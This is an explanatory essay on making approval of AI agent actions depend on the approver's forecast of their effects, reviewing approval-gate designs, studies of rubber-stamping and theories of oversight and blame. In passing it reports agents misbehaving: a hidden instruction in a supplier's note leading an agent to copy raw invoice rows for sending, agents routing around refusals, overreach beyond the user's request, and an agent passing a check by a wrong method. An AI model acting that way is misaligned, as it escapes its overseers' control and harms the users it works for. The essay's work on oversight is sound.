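# Requiring people to predict an AI agent's effects before they approve its actions

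## What would it mean to make approval depend on a forecast?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, edit files, send messages or move money. Many agent products ask a person for permission before some of these actions. Today, the person's approval counts however little they understood. Under a forecast requirement, it would count only if they had predicted what the action would do in its setting, or had shown that they can make such predictions.

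### Agents, tool calls and approval gates

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as any AI system with tools that let it act. Michael and Roesner (2026) use much the same definition in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, their review of permission systems.

An agent's model only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request called a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a file-deletion tool and the path of the file to delete. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model for its next step. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

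An approval gate sits between an agent's request to use a tool and the execution of that request. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the developer's program receives the tool's name and inputs, and the agent waits as long as necessary for the program to return an answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software surrounding the model enforces the permission rules in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so the gate does not depend on the model obeying them. Most calls never reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the gate as a filter in which fixed rules block some actions, other rules let low-risk actions through, and a person sees the rest.

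Products differ in which actions need approval. In its manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox (a walled-off part of the computer) and asks for approval to go outside it, for instance to edit a file elsewhere or open a new website. Some agents don't ask for approval where a user might expect them to. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, though it needed permission to do so elsewhere.

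The approver is the person who approves or blocks an agent's actions at the gate. In several products, a machine reviewer, meaning a separate AI model, can now do this instead, as in OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

### What the approver sees, and which actions matter

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found approval gates in 15. The typical prompt was a raw command on a single line. ChatGPT Actions and the general-purpose agent Manus showed less by default, little more than a question about whether to allow the action. A few systems showed a plan or a before-and-after comparison of an edited file. The sample approval card in Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* has a dollar amount, a short description, the requester's name and two buttons.

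The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Approvers still rely on such surface features. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 32% said they check the file the request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title.

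The candidates for forecasting are consequential actions, not routine ones such as file reads. Definitions of consequential actions often include those that are hard to undo, large, or reach outside the organisation. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* puts financial transactions, data deletion and external communications in its higher-risk tier and lets read-only operations proceed without human approval. The Model Context Protocol (2026) offers tool builders four yes-or-no labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it destroys anything, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether it touches outside systems. Its maintainers reported that, as of March 2026, no client program displayed these labels as context in its approval prompts.

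Harmful actions also vary in severity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a severity scale from 0 to 10 in a study of such actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

A forecast requirement limited to irreversible actions would probably apply to few tool calls. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude classified a sample of nearly a million tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough, because Claude saw each call in isolation and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. A requirement that covered every approval prompt would require many more forecasts. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise some code can set off dozens of prompts.

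### Three things a person might predict

Suppose an agent is tidying an online shop's customer database and requests permission to delete all accounts labeled "inactive". The approver expects the command to delete 1,200 rows and is about to say yes, but doesn't know that deleting an account in this database also deletes its orders (a "cascading delete"). The command would remove the 1,200 accounts and 8,400 order records.

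The approver might try to predict what the agent will do next, which is called behaviour prediction. After the deletion, the agent might clear out the backups, which hold inactive accounts too. If the approver refuses the deletion, the agent might look for another way to shrink the database. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described refusing several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The same person had also approved an action expecting the agent to do one thing, then seen it do something different.

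Effect prediction means working out what will change if exactly this command runs. Some changes are immediate. The command deletes the accounts and the orders together, and anyone with access can count the missing rows a few seconds later. A dry run, which means running the command in a copy of the database or in a preview mode, will often give the count beforehand.

Other effects may take weeks to appear. For example, a customer asks for a refund and the shop cannot find the purchase, or the finance team closes the quarter and the sales figures no longer add up. These effects matter most to the business, but they are the hardest to check a forecast against, because other events will also have influenced the results by the time they appear.

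Skill at one of these does not necessarily carry over to the others. A developer who has worked with an agent for a year may know its habits well but not how the shop's database fits together, and the database administrator may have the opposite problem. A correct forecast can also miss what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and some steps later the agent requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. An approver can correctly predict that the auditor will receive report.csv without noticing that the file contains raw invoice rows.

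The shop's approver has a similar problem. The action will delete exactly 1,200 accounts, as expected, but it will also delete orders. Whether a forecast requirement reveals this therefore depends heavily on its wording. Asking "how many accounts will this delete?" would not reveal the loss of the orders, but asking "what will this change anywhere in the database?" might.

### Four forms of the requirement

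The lightest form of the rule requires the approver to read a statement of what the action would do. Approval is valid only if the screen showed this statement first, so the gate blocks any request whose effects nobody can state. For the shop, the statement might be "deletes 1,200 accounts and 8,400 linked orders", and the approver would probably stop. But that depends on where the statement comes from. An agent paraphrasing its own command might well write "deletes 1,200 inactive accounts", which leaves out the orders.

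Hossain and colleagues built a gate close to this form. Their software keeps its own record of what the agent did and which files it made from which, ignores the agent's own account, and shows a short statement of the pending action's combined effect above the buttons. Where the record has gaps, the software returns "unknown", and the version they tested as an automatic block stops unknown actions from running. They also tested the screen on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. People who saw only a conventional short description approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Those who saw a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%, and those who saw the consequence statement still approved 24.2%. The difference between the log and the statement may be due to chance, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval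 from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Most of the gain therefore came from giving people the facts at all. People can also easily approve without reading, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts.

A stricter rule would disable the approve button until the approver writes down an expected effect. This would stop people who click by reflex or cannot say what the command does, but it would not by itself stop people whose forecast is wrong. The shop's approver would type something like "removes about 1,200 rows from the accounts table, nothing else", and the deletion would go ahead. Software could catch such errors by comparing the forecast with a dry run. If the approver expected 1,200 rows and the dry run showed 9,600, the gate could hold the action until someone explained the mismatch. Without a dry run, the forecast would at least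 record what the approver believed. The forecast would also have to lapse if the agent later changed the command. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact inputs for a similar reason.

The approver could instead give a probability, which the system scores once the outcome is known. Suppose the shop's approver gives a 95% probability that nothing outside the accounts table will change. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim were true, the score would be (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, close to the perfect score of 0. But the claim is false, so the score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

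Such a rule could immediately block an action if the approver's confidence fell below some threshold. An approver who felt unsure about linked records and said 70% would then send the request to a colleague. The rule could also withdraw approval rights from people with poor scores. But it could not protect the shop from a confident mistake, because the forecast is scored only after the orders have gone.

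The most demanding form tests people before giving them approval rights. Nobody could approve changes to the customer database until they had correctly forecast the effects of enough practice commands, presumably including a few deletions with linked records. The rule alone would not block any approval by someone who had passed. The shop's approver might have failed the test and never been given approval rights, or they might have passed in the spring and clicked through in the autumn without looking. Passing a test on databases would also be weak evidence that the same person understood payments or network settings.

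These forms are ordered by how much they burden the approver, but the more burdensome forms do not always protect better. For this deletion, a plain statement based on a dry run would very likely have given more protection than a scored probability. An organisation can also combine the forms, for example by testing its approvers and then requiring written forecasts only for deletions and payments.

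Standing permissions complicate all four. Many products let the approver choose "always allow", after which matching requests no longer need approval. A forecast for one command is then not enough, because the approver is also agreeing to commands the agent has not yet written. AWS advises builders to tie each such grant to a specific command, input pattern or resource, and to exclude higher-risk operations or make people reconfirm them regularly. A forecast requirement would need a similar limit, or one good prediction could authorize many actions that nobody had predicted.

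### Whether any product works this way

No deployed agent product appears to impose a forecast requirement in any of these forms. Wang and colleagues catalogued the responses that production systems accept from approvers, and none is a prediction. Approvers can allow or deny an action, and some products also let them edit it, send the agent a comment, or have the system remember their choice. That survey dates from April 2026, but Anthropic's developer documentation lists much the same options, and its basic example accepts "y" as approval and treats anything else as a refusal.

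The reading form is closest to existing practice, though it exists mostly as advice. AWS tells builders to store an action's potential consequences alongside the request, and warns that showing only the proposed action turns review into a formality. Cloudflare recommends showing users exactly what the action will do. Salerno and colleagues would also show whether the action can be rolled back, and how. These recommendations concern what the approver is shown, and an approval is still valid if the approver ignores that information.

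Some companies may already ask for a forecast in their in-house systems. Anthropic's kit lets developers replace the yes-or-no prompt with their own screen, and adding a box for the expected effect would be a small change. Surveys of commercial products would not include such in-house systems.

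## Why should an approver have to foresee the effects?

The case for a forecast requirement comes down to a four-step argument:

1. An approval should add a judgement that the agent lacks.
2. A judgement about an action is a judgement about its effects.
3. Someone who cannot foresee the effects in context cannot make that judgement.
4. So that person's approval adds nothing and should not count.

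The online shop's approver, for example, was ready to say yes without knowing about the linked orders. If the agent had also missed them, the approver knew nothing useful that the agent didn't, and the approval step did not protect the shop. It may even have done harm, because colleagues would have assumed that somebody had checked.

The argument is strongest for approvals meant to prevent harm. Approvals also serve other purposes, and even an approver responsible for preventing harm can sometimes rely on someone else's prediction of the effects.

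### Foresight and responsibility

The closest match in the research literature is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. To do that, a person must be able to change what the system does or what follows from it (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be in charge of their own actions (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

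In their account, epistemic access includes foresight, which means knowing what effects each possible intervention will have. An approver can usually allow the action or refuse it, so they need to know roughly what would follow from either choice. The shop's approver was awake, meant well and had a working refuse button, but lacked this knowledge.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. Philosophers often call the second requirement, knowing enough, the knowledge condition. It explains why few people would blame a nurse who gives an injection from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled. By the same reasoning, an approver who had no way of knowing about the linked orders is not responsible for losing them. The gate would then fail to provide a responsible decision-maker, even if the organisation added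 it for that purpose.

Negligence law also connects fault with foresight. An injured person typically has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and an injury, according to the legal publication Lawfare. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) treats foreseeability as central to tort law, the wider body of law on civil wrongs. But courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, not what the defendant actually foresaw. A reasonable database administrator would look for linked records before a bulk deletion, so an approver who had never heard of cascading deletes might still be at fault. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that AI tools make this standard harder to apply because they put opaque, statistically derived code between a person's choice and its consequences.

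Negligence law supports the claim that people should not be liable for harms that nobody in their position could have foreseen, but it does not show that an approval is void because the approver did not foresee the effects. A careless approval is still an approval, and the approver may be liable for it.

One philosophical account of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons includes a condition called tracing. Someone can be responsible for an outcome they could not control at the time if they were responsible for getting into that position. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but chose to drink before driving. For an autonomous system, tracing requires that at least one person among its designers and users can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that the same person also understands that others may rightly hold them to account. If a weapon's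 programmers know its limits but think the commander answers for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, the account considers the weapon outside meaningful human control.

Agent products could easily separate knowledge from responsibility in the same way. The developer would know where the agent fails, but the approver, whose name is in the log, would be responsible. However, someone other than the approver could foresee the effects, such as the engineer who wrote the deletion script or the administrator who set the agent's permissions. Tracing therefore supports a rule that some accountable person must have foreseen the effects, which is weaker than requiring the approver to predict them.

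Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, also doubt that the approver alone can supply what oversight needs. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In their account, overseeing an agent requires knowing its abilities and limits, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time when it fails. Builders tend to concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done. They call oversight "nominal" when the other three are missing.

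Passi and Singh also want overseers to be able to anticipate failure, which means understanding the task and the agent well enough to recognise trouble as it begins. This demands less than a forecast for every action, but users may still need help to do it. In one study they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh conclude that the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them must make oversight possible, for example by providing readable records, training and time. Testing approvers' forecasts without giving them such support would go against that advice.

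### Who takes the blame for a blind approval

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen when responsibility goes to someone with little knowledge or control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument showed them the cooling water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They could not foresee what shutting off the pumps would do because the control room did not show them the reactor's state. About two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on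 human error.

Another case is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been watching television on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, Riess and Sottile report in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment*. It seems fair to blame her for watching television, but Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, since attention tends to drift when a machine does nearly all the work.

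Elish's closest parallel to an approval gate is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015. Before the car changed lanes by itself, the driver would "sign off" by clicking the turn signal. A driver could do this without looking, and would still be responsible for the lane change.

Software companies can create a similar mismatch through their terms of use. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines the coding tool Cursor.

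Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the code it suggests. One of Cursor's products can do that evaluation itself, using criteria the user set once, and record the result as an approval.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer's product. Elish notes that investigators had spent months studying the causes before the story became public. She is writing about public blame, which can differ from a court's decision.

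A forecast requirement could protect approvers if it stopped organisations from treating an uninformed click as accepting responsibility. It could also expose approvers to more blame. If the shop's approver had written "removes about 1,200 rows, nothing else", the shop would have a signed statement vouching for the deletion. A fair requirement would have to give approvers the means to forecast well. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) ties accountability to suitable understanding, access to evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. At the shop, that would mean at least a dry run, enough time to read it and the power to say no.

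Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, objects more broadly to relying on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift blame onto the staff who operate them. In the *Loomis* case, for example, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing and trusted them to use their discretion.

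Better overseers would not fully answer this objection, because they could make a bad system look even more legitimate. A company could give an unreliable agent access to customer records and cite its certified forecasters as the safeguard. Green instead wants institutions to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight. A forecast requirement could provide some of that evidence about people, but it would not establish whether the agent should be used for the task.

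### Approvals that check permission or intent

Approval can serve purposes other than correcting the agent. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role for a person in an automated process. Besides correcting errors, the person may slow the process down, respect the dignity of those affected, or be someone to hold accountable.

For agents, authorisation is probably the most important of these other jobs. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, requires explicit human confirmation for high-risk actions such as signing contracts and transferring funds. The software can establish whether the agent may attempt such an action, but a person has to take final responsibility for it. Similarly, when an agent asks to book a $400 flight, the traveller decides whether they want to spend their money this way, and even an excellent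 forecaster could not decide that for them.

The traveller still has to know what they are agreeing to, including the dates and whether the ticket is refundable, but they don't have to predict how the airline will process the booking. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may technically do from what the user intended. Users can often judge what they intended better than anyone else can.

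An approver may also need to know an action's effects to judge whether it is permitted. For example, an approver could not tell whether sending the auditor's report.csv was within the user's instructions without knowing what the file contained.

Some of the other purposes of approval do little to justify approving an action without foreseeing its effects. If the aim is to slow the agent down, a timer would do that without the pretence of a review. An approver who is there only to put a name in the log is in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for outcomes they had little control over.

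### Right results by the wrong method

Judging an action can involve more than judging its results. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead, it used the speeds of a single fly, which happened to be close to the group's. The result fell within the permitted margin, so the agent initially passed. An approver who had correctly predicted the output would have missed the mistake.

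A defender of the argument could reply that a bad method has bad effects later, when the agent picks an unusual fly. That seems right for the flies but works less well for promises and prohibitions. Suppose the shop has promised never to share home addresses with suppliers, and an agent asks to send a supplier a list of them. The approver should refuse, even if they can't predict any harm to a customer. They do need to know that the list contains addresses and where it will go.

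So the argument needs a broader account of judgement. An approver needs to know what the action will do and have a standard to judge it by, such as a promise, a scientific method or a limit on acceptable losses. A forecast provides only the first.

### Borrowed and partial foresight

People reasonably approve many things whose effects they couldn't predict themselves. Pilots follow collision-avoidance systems in emergencies, relying on engineers and inspectors they have never met. At the shop, a database administrator might have written a deletion procedure, tested it on a copy of the database and made it check for linked orders. If the agent follows that procedure exactly, an approver who knows nothing about databases can sensibly approve the deletion, because the administrator has already worked out its effects.

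But the approver still has to judge whether the procedure covers this case. If the administrator tested it only on accounts that had never placed an order, the test doesn't show how the procedure affects accounts that have. So the approver needs to know which conditions the procedure depends on, or the software needs to check them.

Relying on a summary of an action's consequences carries a similar risk. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could lead reviewers to trust the software too much, the problem they were trying to reduce. They want each claim to link to evidence that the reviewer can inspect, but they have not yet tested whether reviewers catch wrong summaries.

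Approvers can also know enough without knowing the details. Sterz and colleagues ask only that overseers know enough to achieve their objectives. The shop's approver only needed to realize that deleting accounts might delete other records. They could then have refused, or asked for a dry run, without guessing that the number was 8,400.

Lawyers face a related question when agents cause harm. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to claim that a harm was unforeseeable because the precise chain of events was new or obscure, and rejects this reasoning because it puts responsibility in the wrong place. If a developer can be at fault without foreseeing the exact chain of events, it would be odd to demand that an approver foresee it.

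The approver has to foresee a danger specific enough to change what they do. For example, they might check for linked records before a deletion but not before a file read. A prediction that "something might go wrong" is too vague to help because it applies equally to every request.

### Is a poor forecaster's veto worth having?

The conclusion that a poor forecaster's approval adds nothing is too strong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the approver recognises only one danger, the deletion of backups. Five of the harmful requests would delete backups. The approver refuses those five and approves the rest, including the other 15 harmful ones. The unsafe approval rate is 75%, which is poor, but the refusals still protect the shop's backups.

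Someone who refuses a quarter of all requests at random also stops five harmful requests on average, but turns down 245 harmless ones. Their approval gives no information about whether a request is harmful, because 15 of the 750 requests they let through are harmful, the same 2% as before. For the approver who knows about backups, the share falls to 15 in 995, or about 1.5%. That person's approval is some evidence that a request is harmless, though probably not enough to justify running a dangerous command.

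There is some evidence that people with imperfect foresight can stop real errors. Green doubts that people can oversee algorithms reliably, but also cites staff who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

Whether to disqualify a weak approver depends on what would happen instead. If the request goes to someone who understands the database, the shop is safer. If the company removes the gate, it loses the five refusals. A forecast requirement could avoid this by applying only to approvals, so that anyone could still refuse a request. Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive press of a stop button as effective oversight when a factory robot is about to injure someone. But refusals can also do harm, as when blocking a security update leaves a system exposed. Hossain and colleagues would not count an approval screen as a success if it reduced unsafe approvals by making people reject everything.

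A veto also has to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which records the reviewer's rejection but does not block the action. An agent may also look for another route after a refusal, so Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

### Which approvals depend on foresight

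The argument is strongest when the approver is the last check on an action that could do serious harm, and nobody else has worked out what the action will do in this setting. The shop's deletion is such a case. Approval should count only if the approver can foresee the main kinds of damage, though they need not foresee the exact number of rows deleted.

An approver who relies on a tested procedure needs to foresee less. They have to know whether the case is of a kind the procedure's author foresaw, and the organisation has to be able to hold that author to account. An owner who authorises a purchase needs to understand its terms, and someone who enforces a prohibition needs to know whether the action would break it. Both have to predict some effects, but often only the immediate result.

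People need not predict an action's effects to refuse it or make an emergency stop. A person who feels uneasy about a command but cannot say why should still be able to stop it until someone who understands the system has looked at it.

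## How often do people approve agent actions without checking them?

People approve nearly every request an agent makes, and most still approve when a researcher inserts a request they should refuse. In the largest test so far, 86% of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People do better in short sessions with plain wording, or when someone tells them to look for errors, but they still miss a lot.

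Some of these failures are rubber-stamping, meaning approval without any check that could have led to a refusal. In others, people tried to check the action but misunderstood what they found. Requiring a forecast would affect these two problems differently, so it helps to know how common each is.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code prompts, and the company has since reported a rate of 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex.

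That may well be right, but we can't tell from the rate alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. An ideal approver refuses only those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the harmful ones. If just one request were harmful, a 97% approval rate would be too low, because at least 29 of the 30 refusals would be mistakes.

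The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But someone may reject a safe plan because they wanted a different feature or a simpler design, so the higher rate doesn't show that users are more alert to danger when they read plans. A plan is also easier to judge than the bare one-line command that Wang and colleagues found in the typical prompt. The gap between 39% and 3% is some evidence that the form of the request affects how often people reject it, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the other reasons people have for rejecting plans.

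Approval rates also exclude actions that never produced a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can in practice run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

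Some users who approve actions without checking them later regret it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so a few reports must involve both problems.

Survey answers are more mixed. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

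Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't explain why, but perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more approval prompts.

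### One dangerous command per session

A planted test avoids the problem with approval rates, because the researcher already knows which request should be refused. Anthropic used one in the study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

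Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. The other 910 approved, an unsafe approval rate of 86.4%. Chance would move these figures by about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may already have been faster at clicking through them. A drop this large probably reflects a real loss of attention, but differences between the testers could explain some of it.

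The announcement does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so how well they told dangerous requests from harmless ones is unknown. As a rough comparison, ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, and at least some of them must have been reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, though, a refusal rate of 5% is not much better than refusing at random.

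The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work, because it was built for the study and contained none of their own code. They had little reason to worry about a destructive command there, and approving one may not have been unreasonable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

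Other features of the study would lead it to understate how often people approve harmful actions. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful. The planted command was clearly dangerous, while the harmful requests that real users face often look like ordinary work. For example, Anthropic's internal incident log describes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository because it misinterpreted an instruction. A person who approves an obviously destructive command is unlikely to catch a mistake like this.

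The 13.6% figure is probably too low for an engineer working on a live database, and it may be too high for subtle mistakes in the middle of a long routine session. The artificial setting is less of a problem for the decline over the session, because the setting was equally artificial at the fifth and sixtieth prompts. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in an announcement that Claude Code would, by default, stop asking users to approve each action.

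Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Presumably somebody approved most of those actions. The figure covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often this happens overall.

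### Short sessions and plain wording

People caught far more in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, which means they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action. They approved 94.1% of the actions the task required and 40.3% of the overreach (96 of 238 decisions).

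It probably helped that the prompts described each action in plain language, that the session ended after 18 actions, and that more than a third of the actions should have been refused. People spent about eight seconds on each decision, so the improvement didn't require long study.

The 40.3% approval rate also overstates carelessness, because some people may have been happy to have the lounge pass. The overreaching action that people approved most often (30 of 34) was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32.4%.

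Another group of 35 people set standing rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which made the agent check with them each time. When asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions, or 66.8%. So people who had chosen to review actions case by case still approved most of the overreach they saw, and more than people who had to decide everything. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group later, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them.

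In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents in a live web environment under four strategies, which differed in how people and agents divided the work and how closely people stayed involved. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but not with equally strong gains in people's ability to intervene once a problematic action was visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement while the agent was running.

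This is a problem for approval gates, which appear at that late stage. It also fits the usage data, in which people often object to plans but hardly ever to commands.

### Checking the wrong thing

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined what people do between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. They gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the code passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. For example, the code for a billing task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. They warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

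Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses, but their eye movements did not reliably reveal poor oversight. Across all tasks, people made fewer eye fixations per minute when they fixed a defect than when they missed one, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

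Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but the extra check was often generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own solution. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects in other ways. In the remaining 34 cases, nearly half of the total, nothing they visibly did would have revealed the defect.

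More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A forecast requirement would directly target this kind of failure. Suppose approvers had to predict the balance the billing code would show after an equal charge and refund. The answer should be zero, and anyone who ran that case would have found the defect. But someone has to think to ask about refunds. A general question about what the code does might well have produced a confident but useless answer.

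Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's work. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that can use a web browser.

In the first study, participants used the existing interface for several jobs at once. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

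The second study gave participants finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. They saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, or a checklist of requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so these percentages are only loosely comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

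In the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared the result with the ordinary interface. Correct judgements rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the new interface, instead of 271. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

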